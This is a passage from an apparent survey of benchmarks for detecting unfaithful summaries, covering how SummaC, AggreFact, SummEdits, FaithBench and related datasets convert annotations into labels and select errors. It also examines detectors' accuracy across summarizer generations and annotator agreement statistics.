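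This result is better than it looks because the detectors' verdicts count only as faithful or unfaithful, so many pairs have to tie. Given the shares in the table, even a detector that accepted all the explicitly and implicitly supported sentences and rejected the rest would have a ranking loss of about 17%.

When LLMs had to choose among VeriGray's own labels, all of them had low recall on both ambiguous and out-dependent sentences, and they usually labeled the out-dependent ones as supported. They may be using background knowledge without detecting that the source lacks it. Discarding both kinds of sentence makes labels more consistent, but it also hides detectors' weakness on sentences that current summarizers often write.

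Finer labels can also help divide the work between detectors and people. When GPT-5 with the web pages accepted only the sentences it labeled explicitly supported, it accepted over 60% of all sentences, with an error rate below 4%. People could then focus on checking the rest.

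## How SummaC and AggreFact turn different annotations into one label

SummaC and AggreFact reuse summaries that other researchers had annotated with ratings, sentence labels or marked spans. To score detectors the same way on all of them, both benchmarks convert each summary's annotations into a single yes-or-no label.

| Dataset | News source | What annotators recorded | Summaries in SummaC | Summaries in AggreFact |
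|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DM | Correct or incorrect, for ranking summaries of the same article | 1,681 | None |
| XSumFaith | XSum | Spans with intrinsic or extrinsic errors | 2,500 | 1,853 |
| Polytope | CNN/DM | Eight error types, with severity | 1,268 | 1,268 |
| FactCC | CNN/DM | Yes or no | 1,434 | 1,434 |
| SummEval | CNN/DM | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 1,700 | 1,598 |
| FRANK | Both | Sentence labels and error types | 2,246 | 1,246 |
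| Wang'20 | Both | Sentence labels | None | 474 |
| CLIFF | Both | Labels for single words | None | 600 |
| Goyal'21 | Both | Spans with errors | None | 150 |
| Cao'22 | XSum | Labels for names and other entities | None | 696 |

Five of SummaC's six datasets are also in AggreFact, where they make up 79% of the summaries. SummEval and FRANK make up 36% of SummaC and 31% of AggreFact, so results on SummEval, FRANK, SummaC and AggreFact are not independent evidence.

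AggreFact has more datasets than SummaC but fewer summaries, mainly because Tang and colleagues dropped CoGenSumm and removed duplicates. The duplicates included all 1,000 of FRANK's XSum summaries, which are also in XSumFaith.

### The conversion rules

Laban and colleagues call a summary in SummaC faithful under these conditions:

- SummEval: all three experts gave it a 5 for consistency.
- FRANK: a majority of the three crowd workers found no error in it.
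- XSumFaith: it has no intrinsic or extrinsic error.
- Polytope: it has none of five accuracy errors. Three fluency errors don't count.
- FactCC: the original label was "consistent".
- CoGenSumm: the original label was "correct". Each summary becomes a separate item instead of part of a ranking.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in the datasets AggreFact added, a summary is labeled unfaithful if it has at least one unfaithful sentence in Wang'20, or at least one wrong span in CLIFF or Goyal'21.

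A summary that SummEval's experts rated 5, 5 and 4 is unfaithful under the SummEval rule because one expert took off a point. But a FRANK summary would be faithful if only one of its three workers found an error.

The three-sentence vaccine summary with the wrong year in its first sentence is unfaithful under all of these rules if every annotator notices the mistake. If only one of three notices it, the summary is still labeled unfaithful in SummEval but faithful in FRANK.

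FRANK's rule also differs from taking a majority vote on each sentence. Suppose one worker finds an error only in the first sentence, another finds one only in the second, and the third finds none. FRANK's rule labels the summary unfaithful because two of the three workers found an error somewhere. A sentence-by-sentence vote would label it faithful because no majority found an error in the same sentence.

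If each of three annotators independently notices an error 70% of the time, SummEval's unanimity rule correctly labels 97% of unfaithful summaries (1 − 0.3³), while FRANK's majority rule correctly labels 78% (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If each annotator also wrongly objects to 5% of faithful summaries, the SummEval rule mislabels 14% of those and the FRANK rule less than 1%. SummEval's labels should therefore contain more false alarms and fewer missed errors than FRANK's.

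SummaC's figures for SummEval don't fit the stated rule, however. According to *TRUE*, 81.6% of the summaries got a 5 from all three experts, but SummaC labels 90.6% faithful. SummaC includes about 100 extra summaries, but even if all of them were faithful, the 81.6% would rise only to about 83%. The labels probably follow a more lenient rule, such as a majority of 5s. Under a majority rule, the summary with 5, 5 and 4 would be faithful after all.

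### A rule that changed

In SummaC's version of Polytope, only 6.6% of the summaries are labeled faithful. One reason is that the five accuracy errors include omission, so a summary can be labeled unfaithful for leaving out an important point even if everything in it is correct.

For AggreFact, Tang and colleagues changed the rule to count a summary as faithful if its only errors are additions, omissions or duplications. They consider these errors unrelated to factual consistency. An "addition" is presumably unneeded material from the article, since Polytope has a separate type for extrinsic inaccuracies. The new rule fits the usual definition of faithfulness much better.

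The change seems to have had a large effect on detectors' scores. In SummaC, QuestEval had the highest balanced accuracy on Polytope, at 70.3%, while the two SummaC detectors scored 62.0% (SummaC-ZS) and 62.7% (SummaC-Conv). AggreFact reports results separately for older and newer summarizers. On summaries from the older ones, which make up 450 of the same 634 test summaries, QuestEval scored 68.7%, SummaC-ZS 80.2% and SummaC-Conv 79.1%.

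This reversal fits how the detectors work. QuestEval penalizes omissions because it checks whether the summary answers questions generated from the source, as well as the reverse. The SummaC detectors only check whether the source supports each summary sentence. The old rule gave QuestEval credit for detecting omissions, which are not faithfulness errors.

Tang and colleagues left CoGenSumm out of AggreFact because its original task was to rank pairs of summaries, and both summaries in a pair can be faithful or both unfaithful. In the SummaC paper, Laban and colleagues describe the task as ranking a consistent summary above an inconsistent one. Using the labels for classification does little harm if each label is valid for its summary alone, but the conversion is invalid if the labels only show which summary in a pair is better.

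### Identical summaries with different labels

While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that had different labels in different datasets. Of these, 98 were in both FRANK and XSumFaith, and two in both FRANK and SummEval. The researchers decided the correct labels themselves, so AggreFact's labels for these summaries can differ from those in the original datasets.

If FRANK and XSumFaith share 1,000 summaries, 98 conflicts mean they agree on about 90%. But both datasets label most XSum summaries unfaithful (92% in FRANK and 90% in XSumFaith), so chance alone would produce agreement on about 84%, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.4. The conflicts can come from the annotators or from the rules. For example, XSumFaith's annotators marked spans, while FRANK's workers judged sentences and needed a majority to label a summary unfaithful.

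### One cut-off or many

Laban and colleagues turned detectors' scores into yes-or-no verdicts by choosing a separate threshold for each detector on each dataset. They chose the thresholds on one half of the data and measured balanced accuracy on the other half.

SummaC-ZS shows why one cut-off may not suit all summaries. It finds the source sentence that best supports each summary sentence and averages the scores. In an example from Laban and colleagues, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The last one is unsupported, but the average is still 0.67, so the cut-off must be higher than that to reject the summary. A faithful one-sentence XSum summary that rephrases heavily, or combines several source sentences, could easily score below 0.67, and the same cut-off would wrongly reject it.

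Tang and colleagues found that every detector they examined had a higher average cut-off for CNN/DM than for XSum. They explain that XSum's abstractive summaries are harder for detectors to verify, and even the faithful ones get lower scores. CNN/DM summaries stay close to the article's wording, so a smaller deviation can indicate an error.

The AggreFact paper also tested each detector with a single cut-off. The table compares balanced accuracy (%) in the two settings on summaries by the newest models in AggreFact, such as BART and PEGASUS. ChatGPT answered yes or no, so it needed no cut-off.

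| Detector | CNN/DM, separate cut-offs | CNN/DM, single cut-off | XSum, separate cut-offs | XSum, single cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| ChatGPT | 66.2 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 63.9 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 |

On CNN/DM, SummaC-Conv falls from first place to fifth between the two settings, and QuestEval rises from third to first. Tang and colleagues call the ranking "slightly different" in the two settings, which is true only for XSum.

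The cut-offs can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT didn't need one and its score on CNN/DM still fell by ten points. The two settings probably also combine the data differently. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on each dataset when the cut-offs are separate, but it appears to be calculated from all the summaries at once when there is a single cut-off.

Averaging over datasets causes problems when some are tiny. Polytope contributes only 34 test summaries by the newest models, and the detectors' scores on them range from 17.6% (6 of 34) to 97.1% (33 of 34). This is probably because all 34 have the same label, so "balanced" accuracy is just the share a detector gets right. Without these 34 summaries, QuestEval's average on CNN/DM would rise from 63.7% to 66.7%, and SummaC-ZS's would fall from 63.3% to 61.2%.

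*MiniCheck* tested detectors on ten datasets, once with a fixed cut-off at the midpoint of each detector's range and once with a cut-off chosen for each dataset. With the dataset-specific cut-offs, SummaC-Conv's average rose from 62.1% to 71.3%, which moved it from fifth to second among the six earlier detectors tested both ways. The largest of the new MiniCheck detectors gained only 0.4 points.

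Which setting is more informative depends on the use, because choosing a cut-off for each dataset requires labeled examples of the same kind of text. A news company that checks thousands of similar summaries could collect some. Someone checking an unfamiliar kind of document usually has none, so SummaC's scores are too optimistic for that person.

### What pooling gains and loses

Pooling gives researchers a common test and makes it harder for a detector to score well overall by suiting only one dataset. The FactCC detector, for example, scored 75.9% on the FactCC dataset but only 57.6% on XSumFaith and 59.4% on FRANK. SummaC-Conv had the best overall score in SummaC (74.4%), but its scores ranged from 62.7% on Polytope to 89.5% on FactCC. Laban and colleagues trained SummaC-Conv on artificial errors from the FactCC project and tuned it on FactCC's validation data, which may have raised its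 score on that dataset.

SummaC's large total size is a limited advantage because its overall score gives all six datasets equal weight. Polytope's test half has only about 42 faithful summaries, which are less than 1% of the benchmark's test summaries but determine a twelfth of the overall score. AggreFact reduces this problem by weighting datasets by size.

The conversion also discards information about severity and location, including Polytope's severity levels and XSumFaith's spans. If SummaC's stated rule applies, a summary with three ratings of 1 gets the same label as one with two 5s and a 4.

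Error types are also hard to compare across datasets. Tang and colleagues tried to map the types from four datasets onto shared categories, such as intrinsic and extrinsic noun-phrase errors. They checked 30 unfaithful summaries from each of three datasets and found the mapping over 90% accurate, but least accurate for FRANK. They mapped all of FRANK's entity errors to extrinsic ones, so "The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019" would be an extrinsic error even though the source mentions a COVID-19 vaccine.

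The most serious loss is that "faithful" no longer has one meaning. It can mean that every expert was fully satisfied, that two of three crowd workers saw no error, or that one annotator found no accuracy error. A detector can score differently on two parts of SummaC because one rule is stricter, even if it finds errors equally well in both. Pooled benchmarks are therefore much more useful for comparing detectors, with results shown separately for each dataset, than for estimating how often summaries are unfaithful.

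### DiverSumm

*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* applies the same approach to longer and more varied texts. Its benchmark, DiverSumm, pools 563 annotated summaries from five sources: 147 of government reports, 146 of scientific papers from arXiv, and 90 each of chemistry papers, groups of news articles, and meetings.

For the meetings and the news articles, the original annotators rated consistency from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as faithful. For the other three sources, they gave scores from 0 to 1, and a summary counts as faithful if most of its annotators gave it a 1.

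Strict rules affect long summaries most, such as the government report summaries, which average about 15 sentences. DiverSumm has human labels for 3,138 of its 4,686 sentences, so researchers can use graded scores for part of the data.

### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact in 2024 to test detectors on text from newer models, including text other than summaries. Its test set has about 13,000 claims, each with one or more source documents. The original ten datasets are:

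- the CNN/DM and XSum summaries by the newest models in AggreFact
- the interview and council meeting summaries from TofuEval
- WiCE, with claims from Wikipedia and the documents they cite
- REVEAL, with steps from LLMs' reasoning about questions
- ClaimVerify, LFQA, ExpertQA and FactCheck-GPT, with statements from the answers of LLMs or AI search engines

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later added RAGTruth, which contains LLM responses based on given documents. Only four of the first ten datasets consist of summaries, so the overall average mainly measures fact-checking against documents in general.

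LLM-AggreFact still includes the older benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues count 1,017 summaries of more than one sentence in its CNN/DM part, of which 649 come from SummEval and FRANK. The unit of annotation is a "claim", which can be a whole news summary, one sentence from TofuEval or a single fact from FactCheck-GPT. Where a dataset has a "partially supported" label, LLM-AggreFact counts it as unsupported.

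In the 2024 results, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and the largest MiniCheck model averaged 74.7% at less than 1/400 of the cost. Scores differed much more between datasets. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on REVEAL but 59.2% on ExpertQA, where no detector exceeded 60%. A MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters ranks first in the later leaderboard post, which covers models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

Scores from February 2025 for the two news parts show little progress over GPT-4. On CNN/DM, Wizwand's *Fact-checking on AggreFact CNN*, a page that collects published results, lists 68.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 66.8% for GPT-4o and 65.3% for OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 had scored 66.7% in the MiniCheck paper. On XSum, Wizwand's *Fact-checking on AggreFact Xsum* lists 75.7%, 76.4% and 74.8% for the same three models, and GPT-4 had scored 76.5%. Small differences between these scores mean little, because GPT-4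 itself scores only 60.7% on CNN/DM in the 2025 results, six points below its earlier score, and a different prompt or model version could explain that gap.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model trained to give calibrated probabilities, on two parts of LLM-AggreFact. Jev had an AUC of 0.755 on the harder part. This AUC can't be compared directly with the balanced accuracies above.

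## Who wrote the summaries and where the errors came from

The summaries in the eight benchmarks come from very different writers, which complicates any comparison by domain or length. For example, LLMs wrote TofuEval's summaries, while much older systems wrote most of SummEval's. If a detector scores lower on TofuEval than on SummEval, the reason may be that meetings are harder to check than news articles, or that the errors of LLMs are harder to find.

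| Dataset | Who or what wrote the summaries |
|---|---|
| SummEval | 69% old systems, 6% early Transformers, 25% newer models such as BART |
| FRANK | CNN/DM: 60% old systems, 20% early Transformers, 20% newer models. XSum: half old systems, half early Transformers |
| SummaC | Mostly old systems and early Transformers, about 7% newer models |
| AggreFact | CNN/DM: 73% old systems, 11% early Transformers, 17% newer models. XSum: 29%, 29% and 42% |
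| DialSummEval | People and a range of systems, including a pointer-generator network |
| LongEval | People and newer models such as BART and LongT5 |
| SummEdits | People or ChatGPT, with edits by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| TofuEval | Five LLMs |

The groups come from AggreFact, for which Tang and colleagues sorted summarizers by when they appeared. The old systems, such as the pointer-generator network and Bottom-Up, use designs older than the Transformer, the network behind today's LLMs. BERTSum and GPT-2 are early Transformers. The newest group contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, which developers trained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned on summaries. They were new when AggreFact appeared but are older than ChatGPT.

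### Detectors on three generations of summaries

Tang and colleagues suspected that detectors had mainly become better at finding errors that newer summarizers no longer made. These are the balanced accuracies (%) of six detectors on each group, with separate cut-offs for each dataset and group:

| Detector | CNN/DM: old | CNN/DM: early Transformer | CNN/DM: newest | XSum: old | XSum: early Transformer | XSum: newest |
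|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

On CNN/DM, the five specialized detectors scored an average of about 10 points lower on the newest summaries than on the old ones. ChatGPT scored 8 points lower with the yes-or-no prompt and 15 to 23 points lower with three other prompts.

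The old group makes up 73% of the CNN/DM summaries, so a single score for all of them mostly measures how well a detector finds errors in the old ones. QAFactEval, for example, beats QuestEval by 15 points on the old summaries but is two points behind on the newest.

Tang and colleagues explain that old systems made obvious errors, such as repetition. Repetition is not a faithfulness error, and AggreFact's rule for Polytope doesn't count it as one. But if repetitive summaries also tend to contain false statements, a detector could flag them by their repetition without checking any facts.

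The three groups also contain different mixes of datasets, which could explain part of the drop. All of FactCC's summaries are in the old group, and SummaC-Conv, which was trained on FactCC data, scored 89.1% on them. Comparing generations within one dataset avoids this problem. QAFactEval's score still fell from 81.4% to 65.2% within SummEval and from 77.3% to 54.7% within FRANK. SummaC-Conv's score fell from 72.8% to 60.1% within FRANK but rose slightly within SummEval, from 80.1% to 82.7%. SummEval's newest summaries contain few errors, so its figures for that group are less certain.

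On XSum, most detectors did about as well on the newest summaries as on the older ones, or better. But XSumFaith supplied every summary in the two older groups and none in the newest, so any effect of the summarizer is mixed with differences between annotators and labeling rules. The result therefore doesn't show that newer errors are as easy to find as older ones.

The types of error changed surprisingly little between model generations. About half of the errors in CNN/DM summaries were extrinsic, slightly fewer in newer models, and the share in XSum stayed at about 70%. However, annotators of different datasets disagreed about the same model. In BART's XSum summaries, the Goyal'21 annotators found more intrinsic errors, while the CLIFF annotators found more extrinsic ones. A slight change between generations could easily come from such differences between annotators.

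Some researchers have followed Tang and colleagues' advice to test detectors on newer summaries. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a detector that also explains its verdicts, uses only AggreFact's newest group of summaries. But *Thomson* uses 1,650 summaries from CoGenSumm and XSumFaith, which date from 2019 and 2020. A good score on those is weak evidence that a detector can find errors made by current LLMs.

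### How SummEdits produces its errors

SummEdits avoids old summarizers by creating its own errors. Laban and colleagues used a protocol with three steps:

1. **Check a starting summary.** An annotator reads a source text and a "seed" summary, and rejects the summary if it is unfaithful or badly written. Only 58% passed. ChatGPT wrote the seed summaries for five of the ten domains, and 17.8% of these were unfaithful.
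2. **Make many small edits.** GPT-3.5-Turbo writes numerous versions of the summary, each with minor changes. Some changes alter the meaning, while others only replace words with synonyms.
3. **Label the edited versions.** The same annotator judges each version, and the researchers remove the borderline cases.

Using the same annotator saves time because that person already knows the source and only has to judge the changes. The whole benchmark took about 150 hours, or less than a minute and a half per edited summary.

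Laban and colleagues distinguish four types of edit that make a summary unfaithful. The examples below are shortened:

| Type of edit | Original | Edited version | Share of unfaithful summaries | GPT-4's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entity or phrase | An alliance with the Volscians will endanger Rome. | An alliance with the Romans will endanger the Volscians. | 78% | 82.2% |
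| Antonym | The training data is limited. | The training data is abundant. | 48% | 81.3% |
| Invented fact | Staff must delete TikTok from their work devices. | Staff don't have to, but should still remove it from their personal devices. | 22% | 87.0% |
| Negation | The agent explains insurance plans, prices and discounts. | The agent explains plans, but not prices or discounts. | 18% | 92.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many summaries contain more than one type of error. They are also approximate, because a GPT-4 classifier assigned the types and because the categories overlap. The TikTok example counts as an invented fact but also contains a negation.

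Annotating SummEdits cost about $3,000, or $300 per domain. Laban and colleagues estimate that conventional annotation would cost $6,000 per domain, assuming about 600 summaries, 30 minutes of work per summary as in FRANK, and pay of $20 an hour. Part of the saving may come from using fewer annotators, because FRANK had three workers per sentence and most SummEdits summaries had one annotator.

Like SummEval, the benchmark is less varied than expected for a set of 6,348 summaries. With about 400 source texts and a pass rate of 58%, it has roughly 230 seed summaries and about 27 edited versions of each.

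In 2023, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 65.7% for QAFactEval and an estimated 90.9% for people. When GPT-4 could also see the seed summary, as the human annotators could, it reached 88.9%, which closed most of the gap with people. Developers have since replaced these models.

### Edited errors compared with natural ones

Editing errors into summaries lets researchers choose the domain, produce enough unfaithful summaries for a stable score, and locate each error by comparing the edited summary with the original. *PrefixNLI* (2025), a study of detecting errors while a model is still generating text, uses this comparison to find the unfaithful words in SummEdits. It combines these edited errors with natural ones from RAGTruth, where annotators marked the unfaithful words by hand. Annotators also agree more about SummEdits than about most natural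 summaries.

The main disadvantage is that an editor's errors may not resemble a summarizer's. Artificial errors can also vary widely. Before creating SummEdits, Laban and colleagues tested detectors on 150 examples from FactCC's artificial data, in which simple rules had swapped dates, names, numbers or pronouns, or inserted negations. SummaC scored 96.8% on those examples but 58.8% on SummEdits. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) rejects FactCC as a test partly because its artificial errors do not fully reflect those of LLMs.

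The faithful edits can be unnatural too. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* reproduces two faithful versions of the chat summary about butter and milk. In one, Ann asks Mike to "acquire" butter, and in both she confirms "after examining" that there is milk. Few summarizers would choose these words. A detector trained on such data might learn that odd synonyms indicate a faithful summary.

Detector rankings can also change from one benchmark to another. DAE had the highest balanced accuracy of 13 detectors on AggreFact but came eleventh on SummEdits, while PaLM2-Bison rose from tenth to fourth. PaLM2-Bison also beat DAE on the news part of SummEdits (68.4% versus 61.7%), so the other domains don't fully explain the reversal. However, DAE's developers had trained it on XSumFaith annotations, which may have helped it on AggreFact.

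Edited benchmarks also can't show how often errors occur in practice. In SummEdits, 63% of the summaries are unfaithful, compared with 17.8% of the seed summaries that ChatGPT wrote. If a detector correctly classified 82.4% of both the faithful and the unfaithful summaries, about 89% of the summaries it flagged at SummEdits' error rate would be unfaithful. At ChatGPT's error rate, only half would be, although the balanced accuracy is the same.

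Laban and colleagues suggest that SummEdits could also be used to rank summarizers with a method called Near-Negative Distinction, which tests whether a summarizer assigns a higher probability to a faithful text than to a similar one with an error. Because this would test the summarizer on texts it is given, the results may not reflect the errors it makes in its own summaries.

Edited errors are therefore better for testing whether a detector notices particular changes, while natural errors are better for predicting how it will perform on real summaries. Natural errors need continued annotation because summarizers keep changing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists errors that current GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models still made when writing abstracts for that paper, though a single paper can't establish how common such errors are.

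### SummExecEdit

The edits in SummEdits often change several things at once, which makes errors easier to find. Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) created harder edits for *SummExecEdit* by asking an LLM to name one piece of the summary, a replacement for it and the reason the result would be wrong. A program then made the replacement and left the rest unchanged. They call this an executable edit.

In a pilot study, three LLMs edited about 100 summaries, both with executable edits and by rewriting them. Two of the researchers then checked whether each edit was limited to one element, introduced an error and was not trivial. For Claude 3 Opus, the share that met all three conditions was 49% with executable edits and 32% with rewriting. For GPT-4-Turbo, it was 46% and 23%. Executable edits did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, for which the shares were 17% and 18%.

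Thorat and colleagues' benchmark uses edits that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo made to summaries in the ten SummEdits domains. GPT-4-Turbo also filtered out simple edits that changed a date or number or replaced a word with its antonym. This left 2,121 unfaithful summaries, and the team added 2,120 faithful ones from SummEdits.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, at 73.7%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 73.3%. The specialized detectors MiniCheck and AlignScore scored 60.0% and 57.4%. The benchmark seems harder than SummEdits. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 71.3% on SummEdits and 58.5% on this benchmark, although the prompts and perhaps the model versions were different.

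The paper's joint score requires both a correct verdict and a correct explanation of the error. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, at 0.49 out of 1. The score covers only unfaithful summaries, so wrongly flagging a faithful one doesn't lower it. Claude 3 Opus caught 67% of the unfaithful summaries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 54%, but their overall accuracies imply that Opus accepted about 75% of the faithful summaries and Sonnet about 94%.

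The faithful and unfaithful summaries come from different editing methods, so a detector trained on similar data could learn to recognize the method instead of the error. Some labels may also be wrong. In the pilot study, 6% to 8% of the single-element edits by the two stronger models did not introduce an error, and Thorat and colleagues do not describe a human check of every edit in the final benchmark. They did review the 60 unfaithful summaries that all the LLMs accepted as faithful, and found unsupported information, faulty reasoning and subtle changes in meaning, so at least some of the hardest cases are real errors.

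### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead collected difficult natural errors for *FaithBench*. They started with the software company Vectara's leaderboard, which tests dozens of LLMs on the same short passages. Many of the passages come from older benchmarks, including XSumFaith, Polytope, SummEval and FRANK, but the summaries are new.

FaithBench contains summaries by ten LLMs from eight model families: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini, Command-R and Mistral-7B. Five hallucination detectors had judged the summaries, and a summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed. The researchers kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed confusing or unsuitable passages. This left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

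Some passages are designed to induce errors. One describes "Hourglass" as a song by the duo Disclosure and, separately, as an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song appears on Taylor's album. Every name in its summary is in the source, so a detector that flags words not found in the source would miss the error.

Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in this kind of error, marked spans and gave each one of these labels:

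- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is an error. For example, a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours".
- **Benign:** the source doesn't support the statement, but common knowledge or reasoning does. For example, a passage about the price of Tesla's Model S leads to the statement that Tesla makes it.
- **Unwanted:** the statement contradicts the source or adds something that is neither supported nor known to be true. For example, a passage says only that someone ordered a pizza, and the summary calls it yummy.

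A summary with no marked spans is consistent. Otherwise it receives its worst label, in the order benign, questionable, unwanted.

The ranking of summarizers depends on which labels count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third when only unwanted content counted (48% of its summaries), but fell to seventh when questionable and benign content also counted (83%). GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted content, at 40%.

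For detectors, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as unfaithful. The table shows some of their results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) | Helped to select the cases |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3 | No, but GPT-4o did |
| o1-mini | 61.2 | No |
| TruLens with GPT-4o | 61.1 | No, but GPT-4o did |
| o3-mini | 58.9 | No |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | Yes |
| MiniCheck, best version | 55.2 | No |
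| TrueTeacher | 52.9 | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0 | Yes |
| True-NLI | 51.0 | Yes |

RAGAS and TruLens split a summary into claims before checking it. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) released the first version of FaithBench with 660 summaries. The top score on that version was only 58%, so published figures for the benchmark can differ.

### What a score on disputed cases means

The selection method partly explains why so many of these scores are close to 50%. If two detectors give opposite answers about a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is 50%, however good they are in general. If five detectors split three to two, their average accuracy on that summary is either 60% or 40%.

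This doesn't explain the low scores of detectors that had no part in the selection, such as MiniCheck. The cases seem difficult for those detectors too. But they are not necessarily the hardest, because the selection favors summaries that some detectors classify correctly, and an error that all five missed would not count as challenging.

A score on disputed cases is also weak evidence of a detector's accuracy on ordinary summaries. Suppose that 10% of summaries are disputed and a detector is right about 55% of these and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91% (0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 95%), but it would score 55% on a benchmark of disputed cases. Such a benchmark could even reverse the overall ranking of two detectors if one did better on the disputed cases and the other on the rest.

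A different method can also quickly improve low scores on selected cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 56.2% with a simple prompt to 79.5% with FaithJudge, a technique that gives the model human-annotated examples of errors. The higher score measures what a detector can do with such examples, which are rarely available for new texts.

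The same caution applies to summarizers. GPT-4o's 40% rate of unwanted content comes from passages where detectors often disagreed, and Bao and colleagues warn that their error rates and rankings may not hold for other summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested summaries of news articles in Edge, Comet and Chrome and reached the much more favorable conclusion in its title. The two results are compatible because FaithBench deliberately leaves out most of the easy cases.

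## How reliable the labels are

When a detector and a human label disagree, the label may be wrong. Researchers usually judge how reliable labels are by how much annotators agree. A few have also checked existing labels against the source texts, and they found wrong labels each time.

### Published agreement

The table lists the published figures for the six newly annotated datasets.

| Dataset | Agreement | Coefficient | Unit | Scale | Who calculated it |
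|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits | 0.92 (0.82 with borderline cases) | Cohen's kappa | Whole summary | Yes or no | Laban and colleagues |
| SummEval | 0.70 | Fleiss' kappa | Whole summary | 1 to 5 | Laban and colleagues, for SummaC |
| DialSummEval | 0.67 | Krippendorff's alpha | Whole summary | 1 to 5 | Gao and Wan |
| LongEval | 0.64 | Fleiss' kappa | Clause | Yes or no | Krishna and colleagues |
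| FRANK | 0.58 | Fleiss' kappa | Sentence | Yes or no | Pagnoni and colleagues |
| FRANK | 0.53 | Fleiss' kappa | Probably whole summary | Yes or no | Laban and colleagues, for SummaC |
| FRANK | 0.63 | Krippendorff's alpha | Sentence | Yes or no | Lee and colleagues |
| TofuEval | 0.40 | Krippendorff's alpha | Sentence | Yes or no | Lee and colleagues |

FRANK has two published agreement figures, which appear to measure different things. The original 0.58 covers the judgments on all 4,942 sentences. SummaC has one label per summary, so its 0.53 probably measures agreement on whole summaries. Tang and colleagues repeat the 0.53 for AggreFact but list the unit as "sentence", which makes it look like a second measurement of sentence-level agreement.

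The 0.63 that Lee and colleagues report is harder to explain. They used Krippendorff's alpha instead of Fleiss' kappa, but the two coefficients are almost identical with nearly 15,000 yes-or-no judgments. The difference must come from the data, perhaps because they left out some sentences or combined the error types differently.

The 0.64 for LongEval appears to be the average of the values for its stories (0.74) and its biomedical articles (0.53).

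Pagnoni and colleagues also report that, on average, 91% of FRANK's annotators agreed with the majority label for a sentence. With three annotators per sentence and two options, this percentage can't fall below 67%. At 91%, all three agreed on about 73% of the sentences and split two to one on the rest. The majority labels were more reliable than this suggests, since they had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 with an expert's labels on 201 sentences.

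Agreement varies even more among the datasets in AggreFact. Tang and colleagues list agreement of 0.80 for XSumFaith and 0.81 for Cao'22, but only 0.34 for the XSum part of Wang'20 and 0.51 for its CNN/DM part. The corresponding figures for CLIFF are 0.35 and 0.45. They give no figure for FactCC, Polytope or Goyal'21, which together supply almost a third of AggreFact's summaries. Agreement couldn't be calculated for Polytope because each summary had only one annotator.

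### Why the figures are not a ranking

Kappa depends on how evenly the labels are split as well as on how often annotators agree. Suppose two annotators give the same label to 90% of the summaries. If each of them calls half of the summaries faithful, they would agree on 50% by chance:

κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

If each of them calls 90% of the summaries faithful, they would agree on 82% by chance:

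κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The annotators disagree equally often in both cases, but kappa is almost twice as high in one as in the other.

This explains part of the gap between TofuEval and SummEdits. About 84% of TofuEval's sentences on main topics are faithful. At that rate, an alpha of 0.40 means that two annotators agree on roughly 84% of sentences. The same level of agreement would give an alpha of 0.68 if the labels were evenly split. In SummEdits, where 37% of the summaries are faithful, a kappa of 0.92 means that annotators agree on about 96%. TofuEval's linguists did disagree more often, but the two rates of agreement are much closer than the alpha and kappa scores.

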